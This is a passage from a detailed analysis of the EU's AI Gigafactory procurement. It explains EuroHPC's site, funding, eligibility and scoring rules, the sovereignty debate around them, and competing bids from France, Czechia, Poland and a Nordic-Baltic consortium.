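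Lockwood's notes from before the call list one project in this position, the Black Sea AI Gigafactory in Romania. It is unclear what became of it, or whether groups in the other eight countries abandoned plans of their own. The promoters of such a project could build it with private money or wait for a later call. They might also attach it to a consortium with a funded site in another country, since the specifications mention project sites that are not eligible for public funding.

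Companies from the nine states can still take part. EuroHPC restricts where the gigafactories may be built, but accepts consortium members from anywhere in the EU and many countries outside it. Axelera AI, the chip company in ÆTHER, is Dutch.

### Projects with several sites

The rules for a gigafactory with several sites differ according to whether the sites are in one country or several.

Within one country, a single site must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2, whichever lot the consortium enters. A bidder for Lot 2 can make up the remaining 25,000 at other sites, but the EU buys computing time only from the largest site.

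A cross-border consortium may have one site per country, and again one of them must have at least 75,000 chips. The other sites count towards the total. In EuroHPC's example, a site with 75,000 chips in one country and a site with 50,000 in another together qualify as a large gigafactory. Two other passages of the specifications could be read as requiring the main site to meet the full minimum for its lot, which would be 100,000 chips in Lot 2, but the example explicitly allows a main site with 75,000.

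If a bid has sites in more than one country, the EU buys from the site in each host country and divides its money between them. If only one site reaches full scale, each site's share is proportional to its number of chips. EuroHPC gives the example of a Lot 2 bid that opens with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another. The first site would receive €160 million of the €200 million, and the second €40 million. The smaller site must do essential work for the main one, such as backup, load balancing or specialised computing. If two sites in different countries both reach full scale, they split the money equally, even if one is much larger.

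The equal split gives the smaller partner a strong reason to reach 75,000 chips. A partner with 70,000 chips, paired with a site that has 140,000, would receive a third of the EU's money. With 5,000 more chips it would receive half, a gain of about €33 million in Phase 1 and up to €133 million in Phase 2 for a large project.

EuroHPC treats a cross-border bid as a single project, so adding a second country does not increase the EU's total contribution. The governments benefit by sharing the cost of matching that contribution. In EuroHPC's example, one state would presumably pay €160 million and the other €40 million.

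Each state had to choose one lot, which also limits who can work together. France has committed its money to Lot 1 and could share a project with Czechia, Denmark, Finland or Poland. A Franco-German or Franco-Spanish gigafactory would be very difficult to fund because Germany and Spain have committed their money to Lot 2.

### How AION's plan fits the rules

AION has not published a list of sites. LeMagIT expected it to combine several French data centres, which the rules allow as long as one of them is large enough on its own. Ardian and Verne's planned campus near Paris could meet that requirement even at EuroHPC's figure of 120 MW.

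The rules may also solve the timing problem. That campus will probably open too late for Phase 1, but Phase 1 requires only 25,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 17 MW at Bloomberg's ratio and 15–30 MW by EuroHPC's estimate. AION could install them in a smaller data centre that opens sooner, then supply the larger Phase 2 orders from the new campus. EuroHPC lets a consortium supply the EU's computing time from a different site in Phase 2, as long as that site reaches full scale and the bid justifies the change in its technical plan.

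AION's other data centres would receive no EU money in either phase. They would make sense only if private customers filled them, and AION would have to show that they were part of one integrated system. This could require complicated contracts, because the sites are owned by Orange, Verne and OpCore, while EuroHPC expects the consortium to appoint a hosting entity that operates the gigafactory and is legally responsible for it. A bid with a single large campus and few additional sites would be simpler.

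### From signature to full size

A winner signs a framework contract, which sets the general terms for six and a half years, and a first specific contract, which covers the purchases in Phase 1. The 18-month deadline for the first stage runs from the signing, and the five years of payments begin once the site has passed its audit. In its June slides, EuroHPC planned to pay each quarter for the services delivered in that quarter.

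Suppose EuroHPC signed with a medium-size winner on 1 July 2027. The site would have to open by 1 January 2029, and the public buyers would pay for computing time until the end of 2033. If they spent the full €200 million evenly, the consortium would receive €10 million a quarter. It would be paid sooner if it opened the site sooner, which is a reason to use a building that already has power.

Phase 2 has no fixed date. It starts when the additional money is available and the parties sign further contracts. The consortium then has 12 months to install the remaining chips and pass another audit. If Phase 2 started on 1 July 2029 in the same example, the site would have to reach full size by the middle of 2030. The framework contract would then have three and a half years left, too short for five years of payments. But according to EuroHPC's June slides, specific contracts can run for up to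 two years after the framework contract expires, so purchases for Phase 2 could last until the middle of 2035.

The price per unit of performance in a consortium's bid also caps what it can charge when EuroHPC buys more computing time in Phase 2. Newer chips usually do more work for the same money, so the cap should be manageable, but the consortium bears the risk if electricity or chips become much more expensive.

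EuroHPC is also under some pressure. The Phase 1 money comes from a budget that ends on 31 December 2027, so EuroHPC presumably has to sign the first contracts by then.

### The letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm

A bidder also needs a supplier for tens of thousands of advanced chips. Alongside the call, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site, the letters follow from the EU-US trade deal and should give consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware".

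The platform mentions no quantities, prices or delivery dates. A letter of intent does not normally oblige a company to deliver anything, so consortia still have to negotiate their own orders and compete with other buyers. The letters are probably more useful as a political assurance that American policy will not block chip sales to European buyers.

That assurance comes with conditions. EuroHPC told companies in June that a consortium buying American chips would have to comply with any US restrictions on their use, in line with the August 2025 joint statement on trade. Consortia would also have to use all their processors exclusively for the gigafactory and could not transfer them without EuroHPC's consent. The specifications also call for bidders to protect their sites from interference under non-EU laws. This may be formally compatible with following US restrictions, since it mainly concerns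 access to data and control of operations, but a site full of American chips would still depend on US government decisions.

Consortia may buy elsewhere, from suppliers in Europe or in what the EU calls like-minded countries, and may reserve part of their orders for European start-ups. EuroHPC encourages them to introduce European chips by Phase 2 but does not require it. It is firmer on software, expecting a European-controlled system for cloud and AI services to be running within four years of opening. AION's plan to buy the best processors available and add European ones later fits these terms. ÆTHER wants to go further and use European chips from the start.

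## How bids are scored and ranked

EuroHPC puts each bid through a series of pass-or-fail tests, then gives each bid that passes a score out of 100. Half of the final score depends on the quality of the project, a quarter on its size and services, and a quarter on price. EuroHPC ranks the two lots separately and offers contracts from the top of each list until the money runs out. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) give the full method, so a consortium can work out in advance how much a larger site or newer chips would improve its score.

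### Who may bid

A single company or a group can bid. EuroHPC prefers a group to form a joint company for the project, and a group that does so must form it before the deadline. If a group bids without one, every member is liable for the entire contract.

Members can come from the EU, from countries associated with its research and digital programmes, from the OECD, or from states that have signed certain technology agreements. Eligible countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Taiwan. EuroHPC says it allows this because the EU market might not offer everything a gigafactory needs.

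EuroHPC rejects a bid if members join or leave the group after the deadline and before the contract is signed, except after a merger or when a member becomes ineligible, for example because of sanctions. If AION wants Mistral as a member, it has to add the company by 4 February 2027. Mistral could still become a customer later.

A company may be a subcontractor for several bidders, provided those bidders prepare their bids independently. But two bidders may not be subcontractors for each other. If SiPearl bids as a member of ÆTHER and is also a subcontractor of AION, no member of AION can be a subcontractor of ÆTHER, or EuroHPC would reject both bids. The same applies to Equans, the other company in both French groups.

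### Who must control the site

Every bid needs a Coordinator, a lead company or public body established in the EU and controlled by EU entities or citizens. The Coordinator must run the project in practice and have the power to sign contracts for the other members. A company can coordinate bids in more than one lot, but only one bid per lot.

EuroHPC defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence, whether or not anyone uses it. An EU validation service traces the Coordinator's ownership through every layer and identifies all ultimate owners with 5% or more. It also checks vetoes, board appointments, and any loans or commercial contracts that could give an outsider control. In one of EuroHPC's examples, a company counts as non-EU controlled even though EU companies and an EU citizen directly hold 80% of its shares, because foreign owners higher up the chain control 60%.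 The Coordinator must pass this test at the deadline and remain under EU control throughout the contract. Among AION's founders, EDF should pass most easily, since the French state owns it.

The hosting entity, which operates the gigafactory, must be established in an EU country that takes part in EuroHPC, and the site must also be in such a country. Qualified staff employed by the hosting entity or the Coordinator must run the critical systems from inside the EU. Operational data must stay in the EU under the law of a member state, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU.

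The specifications describe an ownership test only for the Coordinator, so a European subsidiary of an American company could apparently be the hosting entity. A European Coordinator would still have to lead the project.

Large foreign cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, can also take part by renting large amounts of capacity as anchor customers, as the public authorities do. EuroHPC lets them manage that capacity and the services they sell on it, and exempts those services from the general sovereignty conditions, including the rule on keeping data in the EU. The operator must still protect the underlying site and screen all users, including the hyperscalers' customers.

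### Exclusion and capacity tests

EuroHPC excludes bidders that are bankrupt, have failed to pay taxes or social contributions, or are guilty of grave professional misconduct. It also rejects bids that involve companies under EU sanctions. Bidders must report financial contributions from non-EU countries so the EU can check for subsidies that distort competition.

The consortium must then show that it is capable of the work:

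- Its average turnover over the last three financial years must exceed €200 million a year.
- In the last three years, it must have built at least one data centre or AI facility with 5 MW of computing power.
- It must have operated and maintained a facility of that size in the same period.
- It must have earned at least €5 million in those three years from selling AI infrastructure services to a varied group of customers.

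Consortia can meet the requirements by combining their members' resources and counting those of subcontractors. The requirements are low, since a finished medium-size site needs 24 times the capacity that counts as sufficient experience. Either EDF or Orange could meet the turnover test for AION on its own, and ÆTHER can combine the turnover of twelve members.

Bids must also meet the minimum chip counts and have a host state that has promised its share of the funding. Most serious consortia should pass all these checks, so the scoring will probably decide the contest.

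### Quality: technical plan, impact and finances

A committee appointed by EuroHPC evaluates the bids with the help of five to seven technical experts and three to six financial experts from an accredited financial institution. In its June slides, EuroHPC JU planned about seven weeks for the checks and the evaluation.

The committee first scores the quality of the project (Part 1). It marks the technical plan, the impact and the finances out of 100 each, and these marks make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the quality score, X1. X1 is half of the final score, and the last column shows how many of the final 100 points each criterion is worth.

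| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum | Worth in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical evaluation (40% of X1)** | **100** | **60** | **20** |
| Objectives and technical quality | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Work plan | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Location and site | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Power infrastructure | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Computing and network infrastructure | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Quality of service, including security | 15 | 9 | 3 |
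| Supply chain security | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Consortium experience and governance | 12 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Performance in AI benchmarks | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| **Potential impact (20% of X1)** | **100** | **60** | **10** |
| Impact on the European AI ecosystem | 40 | 25 | 4 |
| EU added value, including technological sovereignty | 60 | 35 | 6 |
| **Financial feasibility (40% of X1)** | **100** | **60** | **20** |
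| Investment commitment | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Business model and market strategy | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Financial plan, total cost and budget | 40 | 25 | 8 |
| Risk management and scalability | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A bid also needs at least 60 points for X1 as a whole, but this adds no further requirement because the individual minimums in each group add up to exactly 60. EuroHPC eliminates a bid that misses any of the 16 separate thresholds, however well it scores on the others.

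Some of these requirements could be difficult for ÆTHER to meet. A bid that scores below 5 out of 8 for power infrastructure fails, and EuroHPC expects agreements with the grid operator that cover the full expansion. In July, ÆTHER was still hoping for a larger connection. Its land purchases are less of a problem because EuroHPC accepts exclusive negotiations or an option to buy as preliminary evidence that a bidder controls a site.

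A bid's benchmark score depends on what its rivals offer. The benchmarks measure how fast a site trains and runs AI models, and how fully it uses its chips. In each test, the best bid in the lot receives full marks and the others receive a proportional share. To get the 10 points out of 15 needed to pass, a bid must achieve about two-thirds of the best results on average. A consortium with older or slower chips could therefore fail because a rival chose the newest ones. Some tests also measure total output, apparently without adjusting for site size, which would further favour large bids. ÆTHER would run a considerable risk if it relied heavily on new European chips.

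For sustainability, evaluators look at how much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. They rate an overhead of 10% or less of the power used for computing as excellent and more than 25% as poor. They also consider water use, heat reuse, contracts for renewable power, and the ability to postpone less urgent work when the grid is under strain.

The financial experts concentrate on Phase 1. They want signed contracts, binding letters of intent or similar documents from investors, and a forecast that tests the project against changes such as a 20% rise in energy prices. Ardian and Iliad give AION an advantage here. ÆTHER has no financial investor among its founders, so it could struggle to get the minimum of 15 points out of 25 for investment commitment.

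For Phase 2, EuroHPC tells all bidders to assume that the EU will pay the maximum for their lot and that states will match it. The experts will therefore judge long-term business plans that include public money nobody has yet committed.

### Size and the three service layers

In Part 2, EuroHPC adds a score for the site's scale and services (X2) and a score for price (X3). Scale and services are each worth up to 50 of X2's 100 points.

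The scale score depends on the number of H100-equivalents in each phase. A bid receives 5 points for the minimum and up to 25 for a larger number, and the score rises in a straight line between the two:

| | 5 points | 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Lot 1, Phase 2 (total) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Lot 2, Phase 1 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Lot 2, Phase 2 (total) | 100,000 | 200,000 |

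A medium-size bid that doubles its first stage from 25,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents gains 20 points in X2, or 5 in the final score. At about €23,500 per H100-equivalent, the added capacity would cost almost €590 million. Capacity beyond the upper limits earns no points. By Bloomberg's figures, AION's planned first 100 MW could exceed those limits in both phases.

Only sites that qualify for public money count towards scale, and in a single-country project the EU buys only from the largest site. If AION spreads its chips over several French data centres, the smaller ones will not improve its score. The same applies to the second of ÆTHER's two sites near Strasbourg.

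The other half of X2 measures the services that public users will get. EuroHPC divides them into three layers:

- **Layer 1** gives experts managed access to the hardware, with tools for sharing it among users and scheduling work. It suits research institutions and companies that want to install their own software.
- **Layer 2** adds a ready-made environment for developing AI, including standard programming tools and help with tracking experiments. It is for scientists and developers who don't want to manage the machines themselves.
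- **Layer 3** offers finished AI services, such as access to existing models, translation or document analysis. It also includes tools for checking safety and compliance with EU law, and mainly serves public administrations and smaller companies.

Layers 1 and 2 together are worth up to 25 points, and Layer 3 another 25. Bidders without a credible plan to offer Layer 3 services from the start of operations lose a large part of the score, so a consortium whose only experience is in renting out chips would be at a disadvantage. AION has Scaleway to provide cloud services, and ÆTHER has Outscale.

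Public buyers also order computing time by layer. In Lot 1, the first contract splits the time equally between Layer 2, which includes Layer 1, and Layer 3. In Lot 2, 60% goes to Layer 2 and 40% to Layer 3. EuroHPC may vary this mix by up to 10% in the first contract and can change it freely in later ones.

### Price, adjusted for chip performance

Bidders quote two hourly prices for each type of chip they offer, one for Layer 2 and one for Layer 3. A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so EuroHPC makes the prices comparable by dividing each by the chip's performance score, which is 1.00 for the H100.

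Nvidia's B200 scores 3.20, Google's TPU v7 3.34, AMD's MI455X 6.80, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin system 7.26 per chip. A consortium that used only Vera Rubin could build a finished medium-size site with about 10,300 chips.

For chips that are not on the list, bidders calculate the score with EuroHPC's formula. AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. For each length, the formula combines the chip's calculating speed, *C*, with *M*, the speed its memory could support:

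Performance = 1 ÷ (1/*M* + 1/*C*)

The result is always lower than the smaller of the two speeds, so a fast processor with slow memory scores badly. EuroHPC then averages the results across number formats, weighting 8-bit at 37.5%, 16-bit at 35%, 4-bit at 22.5% and 32-bit at 5%. A chip that doesn't support a format normally scores zero for it. This could hurt specialised products such as Axelera's, which ÆTHER wants to use, if they support only some of the formats.

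EuroHPC averages each bid's adjusted prices, weighting them by the mix of layers it plans to buy. The cheapest bid in the lot receives 100 points for X3. A bid that costs 25% more receives 80, and one that costs twice as much receives 50. EuroHPC can reject implausibly low prices.

Phase 2 may use chips that don't exist yet, so EuroHPC will derive its prices from those in Phase 1. It keeps 20% of the original price per unit of performance fixed and adjusts the other 80% for two indices. One follows producer prices for electronics and energy in equal parts, and the other follows the market cost of renting AI chips. If producer prices rose by 10% and rental costs halved, the new price would be 64% of the original:

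0.8 × 1.10 × 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.64

The formula could also produce an increase, but the cap on Phase 2 prices presumably takes precedence.

### The final formula and an invented example

EuroHPC combines the three scores as follows:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

The two bids below are invented. Both are for a medium-size site and meet every minimum. Bid A has the better project, while Bid B offers more computing capacity and newer chips.

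| | Bid A (invented) | Bid B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical / impact / financial marks | 85 / 90 / 80 | 75 / 65 / 75 |
| **X1, quality** | **84** | **73** |
| H100-equivalents, Phase 1 / Phase 2 | 25,000 / 75,000 | 40,000 / 100,000 |
| Scale + service points | 10 + 40 | 42 + 35 |
| **X2, scale and services** | **50** | **77** |
| Nvidia system and score per chip | GB300, 4.55 | Vera Rubin, 7.26 |
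| Hourly price per chip, Layer 2 / Layer 3 | €9 / €14 | €13 / €16 |
| Average hourly price per H100-equivalent | €2.53 | €2.00 |
| **X3, price** | **79** | **100** |
| **Final score** | **74.3** | **80.8** |

Bid B wins by 6.5 points. Bid A scores 5.5 points more for the quality of its project, but Bid B scores almost 7 more for scale and services and more than 5 more for price. Bid B's chips cost more per hour but less per unit of work.

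Both bids would start with about 5,500 physical chips, but Bid B's count as 40,000 H100-equivalents and Bid A's as 25,000, only because Bid B uses a newer generation. If Bid A matched Bid B's capacity in both phases and nothing else changed, it would gain 8 points and win. The formula gives consortia a strong reason to buy the latest chips and build beyond the minimum, even if this somewhat weakens other parts of the project.

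### From the ranking to the contracts

If two bids have the same final score, the one with the higher quality score ranks first. If those are equal too, EuroHPC compares price scores, then scores for scale and services, and finally the total number of chips. The scale and services score can never break a tie, because bids with equal final, quality and price scores must also have equal scores for scale and services.

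EuroHPC's executive director submits a ranking for each lot to the Governing Board and may suggest changes to the order the evaluators propose. The Board makes the final selection, and EuroHPC invites the winners to sign contracts in order of rank, as far as the budget for the lot allows.

The specifications do not prohibit two winners in one country, but the host state must have firm funding available for each. If the state has limited its support to the best bid on its territory, or higher-ranked bids have used up its budget, EuroHPC cannot select another bid there, whatever its score.

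France has promised enough money for only one site. If AION came second in Lot 1 and ÆTHER third, EuroHPC would pass over ÆTHER unless France had committed more money. Passing over ÆTHER would allow EuroHPC to offer the fourth contract to the fifth-placed bid, if that bid came from a country with money available.

Bids that pass the minimums but receive no contract go on a reserve list for 12 months, which the Board can extend by up to 12 more if the bidders agree. If the EU finds more money, it offers contracts to reserve bids from both lots in order of their final scores. But if the additional sum is between €100 million and €200 million, the best remaining medium-size bid goes first, even if a large one has a higher score. A French bid on the reserve list would still need money from the French state.

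The procedure has one round of bids, and EuroHPC does not plan to publish a shortlist. It will disclose nothing about the award until it has sent letters to the bidders. Losing bidders will learn why they were rejected. Those that made the ranking can also ask about the winners' strengths and total prices, but EuroHPC can withhold trade secrets and unit prices. Until the letters go out, news about who is ahead can come only from leaks or from the bidders.

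### The dispute over sovereignty

Henna Virkkunen described the gigafactories as "key to our technological sovereignty" when the call opened, ITPro reported. Critics doubt that the rules will secure that sovereignty. In a March letter, the European AI Forum urged EuroHPC to make rigorous use of its power to restrict companies from outside the participating states (EAIF, 2026). The July rules did this only in part, applying a strict ownership test to the Coordinator but leaving access fairly open for everyone else.

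The exception for anchor customers drew the most detailed criticism, in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (9 September 2026). Bidders must show they can find customers, but those customers need not be European. Open Future argued that the companies with enough demand to make such large sites profitable would probably include the American cloud companies that Europe wants to depend on less. It pointed out that European data centre operators already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return on investment.

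EuroHPC responds that foreign customers can support a gigafactory in its early years without controlling it. Operators must screen users across the whole site, including those using capacity that a hyperscaler rents or resells. If access for a non-EU company might endanger the EU's interests or security, the operator needs approval from the site's public governance body. Bidders that start with a few large customers must also present a plan and timetable for attracting a wider range of European users. Open Future acknowledged this last requirement but still saw a clear tension with the aim of sovereignty.

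The safeguards protect fairly well against foreign interference in how a site is run. They do less to ensure that Europeans use most of a site's capacity, because the specifications set no maximum share for foreign anchor customers. If public orders cover as little of an operator's sales as Octave Klaba estimates, a large contract with a hyperscaler could be very tempting.

The scoring may add to the temptation to sign a long contract with a large cloud company. Such a contract could help a bid's scores for business model and investment commitment, which are worth 10 points together. EU added value, which covers most of the sovereignty criteria, is worth 6 points in the final score, although a bid fails if it gets less than 35 of the 60 marks available. The experts can give credit for these contracts only "to a reasonable extent" and only if the bidder has a plan to diversify, but they will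 decide how much is reasonable.

EuroHPC also seems to have relaxed its position on who may use the gigafactories. In June, it told companies that users could come only from like-minded countries, meaning those whose companies may take part in a bid. The July specifications describe the gigafactories as open to users worldwide, subject to screening.

Open Future also objected that, by paying for very large computing centres before the demand exists, the EU is betting that European AI will need them and steering its development in that direction. This objection would apply even if every customer were European. Bidders must support their forecasts with market analysis and evidence of customer interest, which should expose the weakest plans. But that interest can come from anywhere, so a convincing business plan would not prove that Europe itself needs a site of this size.

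## Bids in France's category: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Poland and the Nordic-Baltic group

AION and ÆTHER are competing with rivals from four other host countries for up to four contracts in Lot 1. A Czech company has a site under construction, and two or three groups are preparing bids in Poland. A Nordic-Baltic consortium plans several sites, the largest of which will almost certainly have to be in Finland. Denmark has offered to host a gigafactory, but it is unclear who would build it. Bids are not due until 4 February 2027, so all these plans can still change.

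### Czechia

České Radiokomunikace (ČRA), a Czech broadcasting and data centre company, is building a data centre called Prague Gateway at Zbraslav, on the southern edge of Prague. Groundwork began in autumn 2025. According to Sedlák's *Největší datové centrum v ČR má dodavatele*, ČRA has since hired the construction company Skanska, which immediately started on the foundations and frame. ČRA plans 26 MW for the site if it loses the EU competition and 77 MW or more if it wins. After EuroHPC moved the deadline to February, e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reported that the data centre would operate even if the bid failed.

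The 26 MW version will have 12 halls with more than 2,000 racks. Computertrends' *Jan Kavalírek bude koordinovat AI Gigafactory v Česku* put the capacity of the 77 MW version at 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would earn full marks for scale in Phase 2. That is about 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly below Bloomberg's ratio for AION, so it is plausible with the latest chips. But EuroHPC asks for 120 MW in Phase 2, so ČRA would have to find more power or convince the evaluators that 77 MW is enough.

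Phase 1 should be easier, because the tender requires only 25,000 H100-equivalents and, at the same ratio, 26 MW could power nearly 34,000. ČRA could open this phase in the building it is putting up anyway, provided it keeps enough space free. This is probably the Czech bid's greatest strength, since a winner has only 18 months to open.

Under a memorandum with ČRA, Bull would supply servers that Taiwan's Foxconn assembles in Pardubice, Czechia. Bull's teams in Prague and Brno would supply the software, according to Sedlák's *Obří české AI datacentrum bude používat servery vyrobené v Pardubicích*. Bull could later add European processors from SiPearl, but the servers due to be built in Pardubice use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so their most valuable component would still be American. About 3,450 of those chips would meet the Phase 1 minimum.

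The French state recently bought Bull from the IT group Atos, so it now owns a supplier to one of AION's rivals. The Czech industry minister, Karel Havlíček, took part in talks with France about the partnership.

ČRA has also found possible customers. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company whose software shrinks AI models so that they run on less hardware, intends to rent up to 30 MW over several years and invest up to €50 million, according to Lupa.cz's *ČRA mají parťáka pro chystanou českou AI gigafactory*. Its investors include Orange, one of AION's founders, according to e15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory*. Renting 30 MW would fill nearly 40% of a 77 MW site, but Multiverse's memorandum only states an intention, and EuroHPC's financial experts may want a firmer commitment. The German company Polarise has also signed an agreement.

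Newstream's *Česko chce evropskou gigafactory pro AI* put the total cost at about CZK 100 billion (€4.1 billion), with ČRA paying CZK 70 billion and the Czech state and the EU paying CZK 15 billion each. The tender does not allow that division, because CZK 15 billion is about €610 million and the EU pays at most €500 million for a medium-size site. Even if the EU and the state both paid the maximum, private investors would have to provide about CZK 75 billion. Most of the private money is to come from ČRA's owner, Cordiant Digital Infrastructure. Multiverse's €50 million would cover little more than 1% of the total cost.

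In June the Czech government approved CZK 2.5 billion (about €100 million) for the first phase, enough to match the EU's contribution. Lupa.cz's *Česko se může ucházet o evropskou AI gigatovárnu za desítky miliard* reported that the government expected to pay between 2028 and 2032 for the computing time it used. Possible uses include training Czech language models and processing sensitive public data. The government can fit five years of payments into that period only if the site opens at the beginning of 2028, less than a year after the new deadline for bids. If it opens later, the government will have to extend the period or buy less computing time.

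Cordiant's ownership of ČRA could complicate the bid, because every bid needs a Coordinator under EU control. Cordiant is an investment company registered in Guernsey and listed in London. If the EU's ownership check found ČRA to be foreign-controlled, ČRA could still operate the site, but another company would have to lead the consortium, and it is unclear which.

The bid is also unusually close to the government. Jan Kavalírek started the Czech application in 2025, when he was deputy industry minister and the government's AI commissioner, and now coordinates the project for ČRA. His former ministry officially supports it. A losing bidder might question how separate the government and the consortium have been, although public support doesn't break EuroHPC's rule against discussing future bids with particular consortia.

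### Poland

Poland has public money and several potential bidders but no obvious favourite. On 3 September 2026 the deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, said he knew of three Polish consortia preparing bids, according to wPolityce.pl's *Powstanie polsko-czeska gigafabryka AI. Jest porozumienie* (2026). A government interview in Rzeczpospolita's *Polska walczy o gigafabrykę AI za 12 mld zł* put the number at two or three.

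One named project is DL AI Gigafactory Poland, which the property company DL Invest Group wants to build in Silesia, the industrial region around Katowice, mainly to serve manufacturers. The Silesian University of Technology, its scientific partner, will help prepare the bid and, if it wins, coordinate the work of other universities, according to nettg.pl's *Gigafabryka AI na Śląsku. Politechnika Śląska dołącza do projektu wartego miliardy euro*. It is unclear how many chips or how much power the company plans, or who else would invest.

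Wrocław's technical university has argued for a site in the city. Its rector warned that Poland would get no gigafactory if businesses split and supported only one city, according to a headline in XYZ's *Gigafabryki AI coraz bliżej. Polska włącza się do projektu*. Rafał Brzoska, founder of the parcel company InPost, has offered to invest up to €100 million in a Polish gigafactory. It is unclear whether he has joined a consortium.

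Brzoska's offer would cover about 4% of a project costing PLN 10 billion (around €2.4 billion). Forsal.pl's *Polska stawia na AI. Rząd otwiera drogę do udziału w europejskiej Gigafabryce* reports that the government expects the investment to exceed that sum, while Rzeczpospolita put it at PLN 12 billion (€2.8 billion). Both figures are far below EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion. A site at either price could not receive the full €500 million from the EU, which would require about €2.9 billion of computing equipment alone. In the interview, the government said the main difficulty was raising capital, since Polish companies are generally smaller than their western rivals and would have to work together.

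Reports differ on how much the Polish state has promised. Forsal.pl gives €100 million, or just over PLN 400 million, for AI services between 2028 and 2033. Geekweek's *Polska buduje potęgę AI. W którym mieście powstanie gigafabryka?* converts the same złoty sum to €135 million, which cannot be right at the current exchange rate. The government later spoke of more than PLN 600 million, or roughly €140 million, so it may have raised its pledge. Any of these sums would match the EU's first-phase contribution to one site, but none would be enough for two. The Polish consortia are therefore competing for the same national money, as AION and ÆTHER are in France.

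Poland can make a good case that it needs the extra computing capacity. The government expects its two AI factories, in Poznań and Kraków, to have about 2,500 AI chips between them when they open next year. Developers of the Polish language models PLLuM and Bielik now have to queue for computing time.

Slow permits could be a serious problem. A Polish data centre takes about 49 months on average, including about 25 months waiting for official decisions, appeals and approvals, according to Polish Data Centre Association figures in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. A winner of the tender has 18 months, so it would need an existing building or a site that already had most of its permits.

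The government says at least ten sites are almost ready for construction, and it is drafting a special law to speed up the work. It wants to settle the outline of the law before EuroHPC picks the winners, so that nobody can accuse it of writing the law for a particular company.

#### The Baltic AI Gigafactory

The original plan for a Baltic AI Gigafactory has probably lapsed. In 2025 Poland was seeking a joint bid with the Baltic states, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The finished site was to have about 30,000 AI chips. The new EU requirements practically doubled that target, and in late 2025 Poland might have had to start again, according to Spider's Web's *Polska wchodzi do gry o procesory AI. Stawką jest miliard euro* (2026).

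The number of chips need not have been an obstacle, because EuroHPC counts H100-equivalents and 30,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips would count as 96,000. The loss of partners matters more, since Estonia and Latvia now appear in the plans of a separate consortium, AI Gigafactory Northern. Lithuania is the only Baltic state still publicly working with Poland.

On 8 July 2026, Lithuania's economy ministry announced a joint proposal with Poland's digital ministry, according to Lrytas' *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą* (2026). Companies, not ministries, will write the bids, so the proposal probably means Lithuania will buy computing time from a Polish site if one wins.

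#### Competition for regional partners

Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia have also said they are ready to use a Polish gigafactory, according to the Polish Data Centre Association. Czechia has been talking to Slovakia and Croatia too, and neither of them has to choose before the selection. Such declarations help bidders mainly by showing regional demand and identifying countries that might contribute national money in Phase 2.

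Poland and Czechia signed a memorandum on developing AI gigafactories in Prague on 3 September. It commits the two governments to cooperation but does not create a joint bid, although wPolityce.pl announced a Polish-Czech gigafactory in its headline. Poland had earlier been asking other governments for mutual promises to buy AI services, which would improve the chances of a Polish site and give Poland access to computing time if the site went elsewhere. The memorandum with Czechia probably has the same purpose. Both countries chose Lot 1, so their companies could still submit a joint bid, but ČRA and the Polish groups appear to be working separately.

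### AI Gigafactory Northern and Finland

On 16 November 2026 five companies announced a consortium called AI Gigafactory Northern. It plans to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru near Tallinn in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia, and a place in Sweden that it has not chosen yet, according to Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, and TelecomTV describe what each founder would do:

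- Nokia, the Finnish maker of telecoms equipment, would supply the network between the sites.
- Nscale, which is British, and Verda, which is Finnish, would provide the platforms for training and running AI models.
- Telia, a Swedish telecoms group, would contribute connections, cloud services and experience in running infrastructure.
- Skeleton Technologies, an Estonian company, would supply power systems that reduce strain on the grid.

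The research institutions VTT in Finland and KTH in Sweden support the project. The consortium has not disclosed the project's computing capacity, power consumption, exact investment or construction timetable, as the Finnish electronics magazine ETN pointed out.

#### Which lot it can enter

The announcement does not specify which lot the group will enter, but it almost certainly has to be Lot 1, because all four countries have committed their money to that category.

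One site in the Nordic-Baltic group must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 2, and Oulu, in Finland, is the only realistic choice. Only Finland, of the group's four countries, is on Agence Europe's list of hosting states, so a full-scale site in Sweden or the Baltic states would lack the required national commitment. It is unclear whether Oulu has the 120 MW that EuroHPC expects, or how much the Finnish government has pledged.

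#### The other three sites

The consortium may build in Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, all EU members that take part in EuroHPC. It is less certain whether those sites can receive public money, because none of the three countries is a hosting state.

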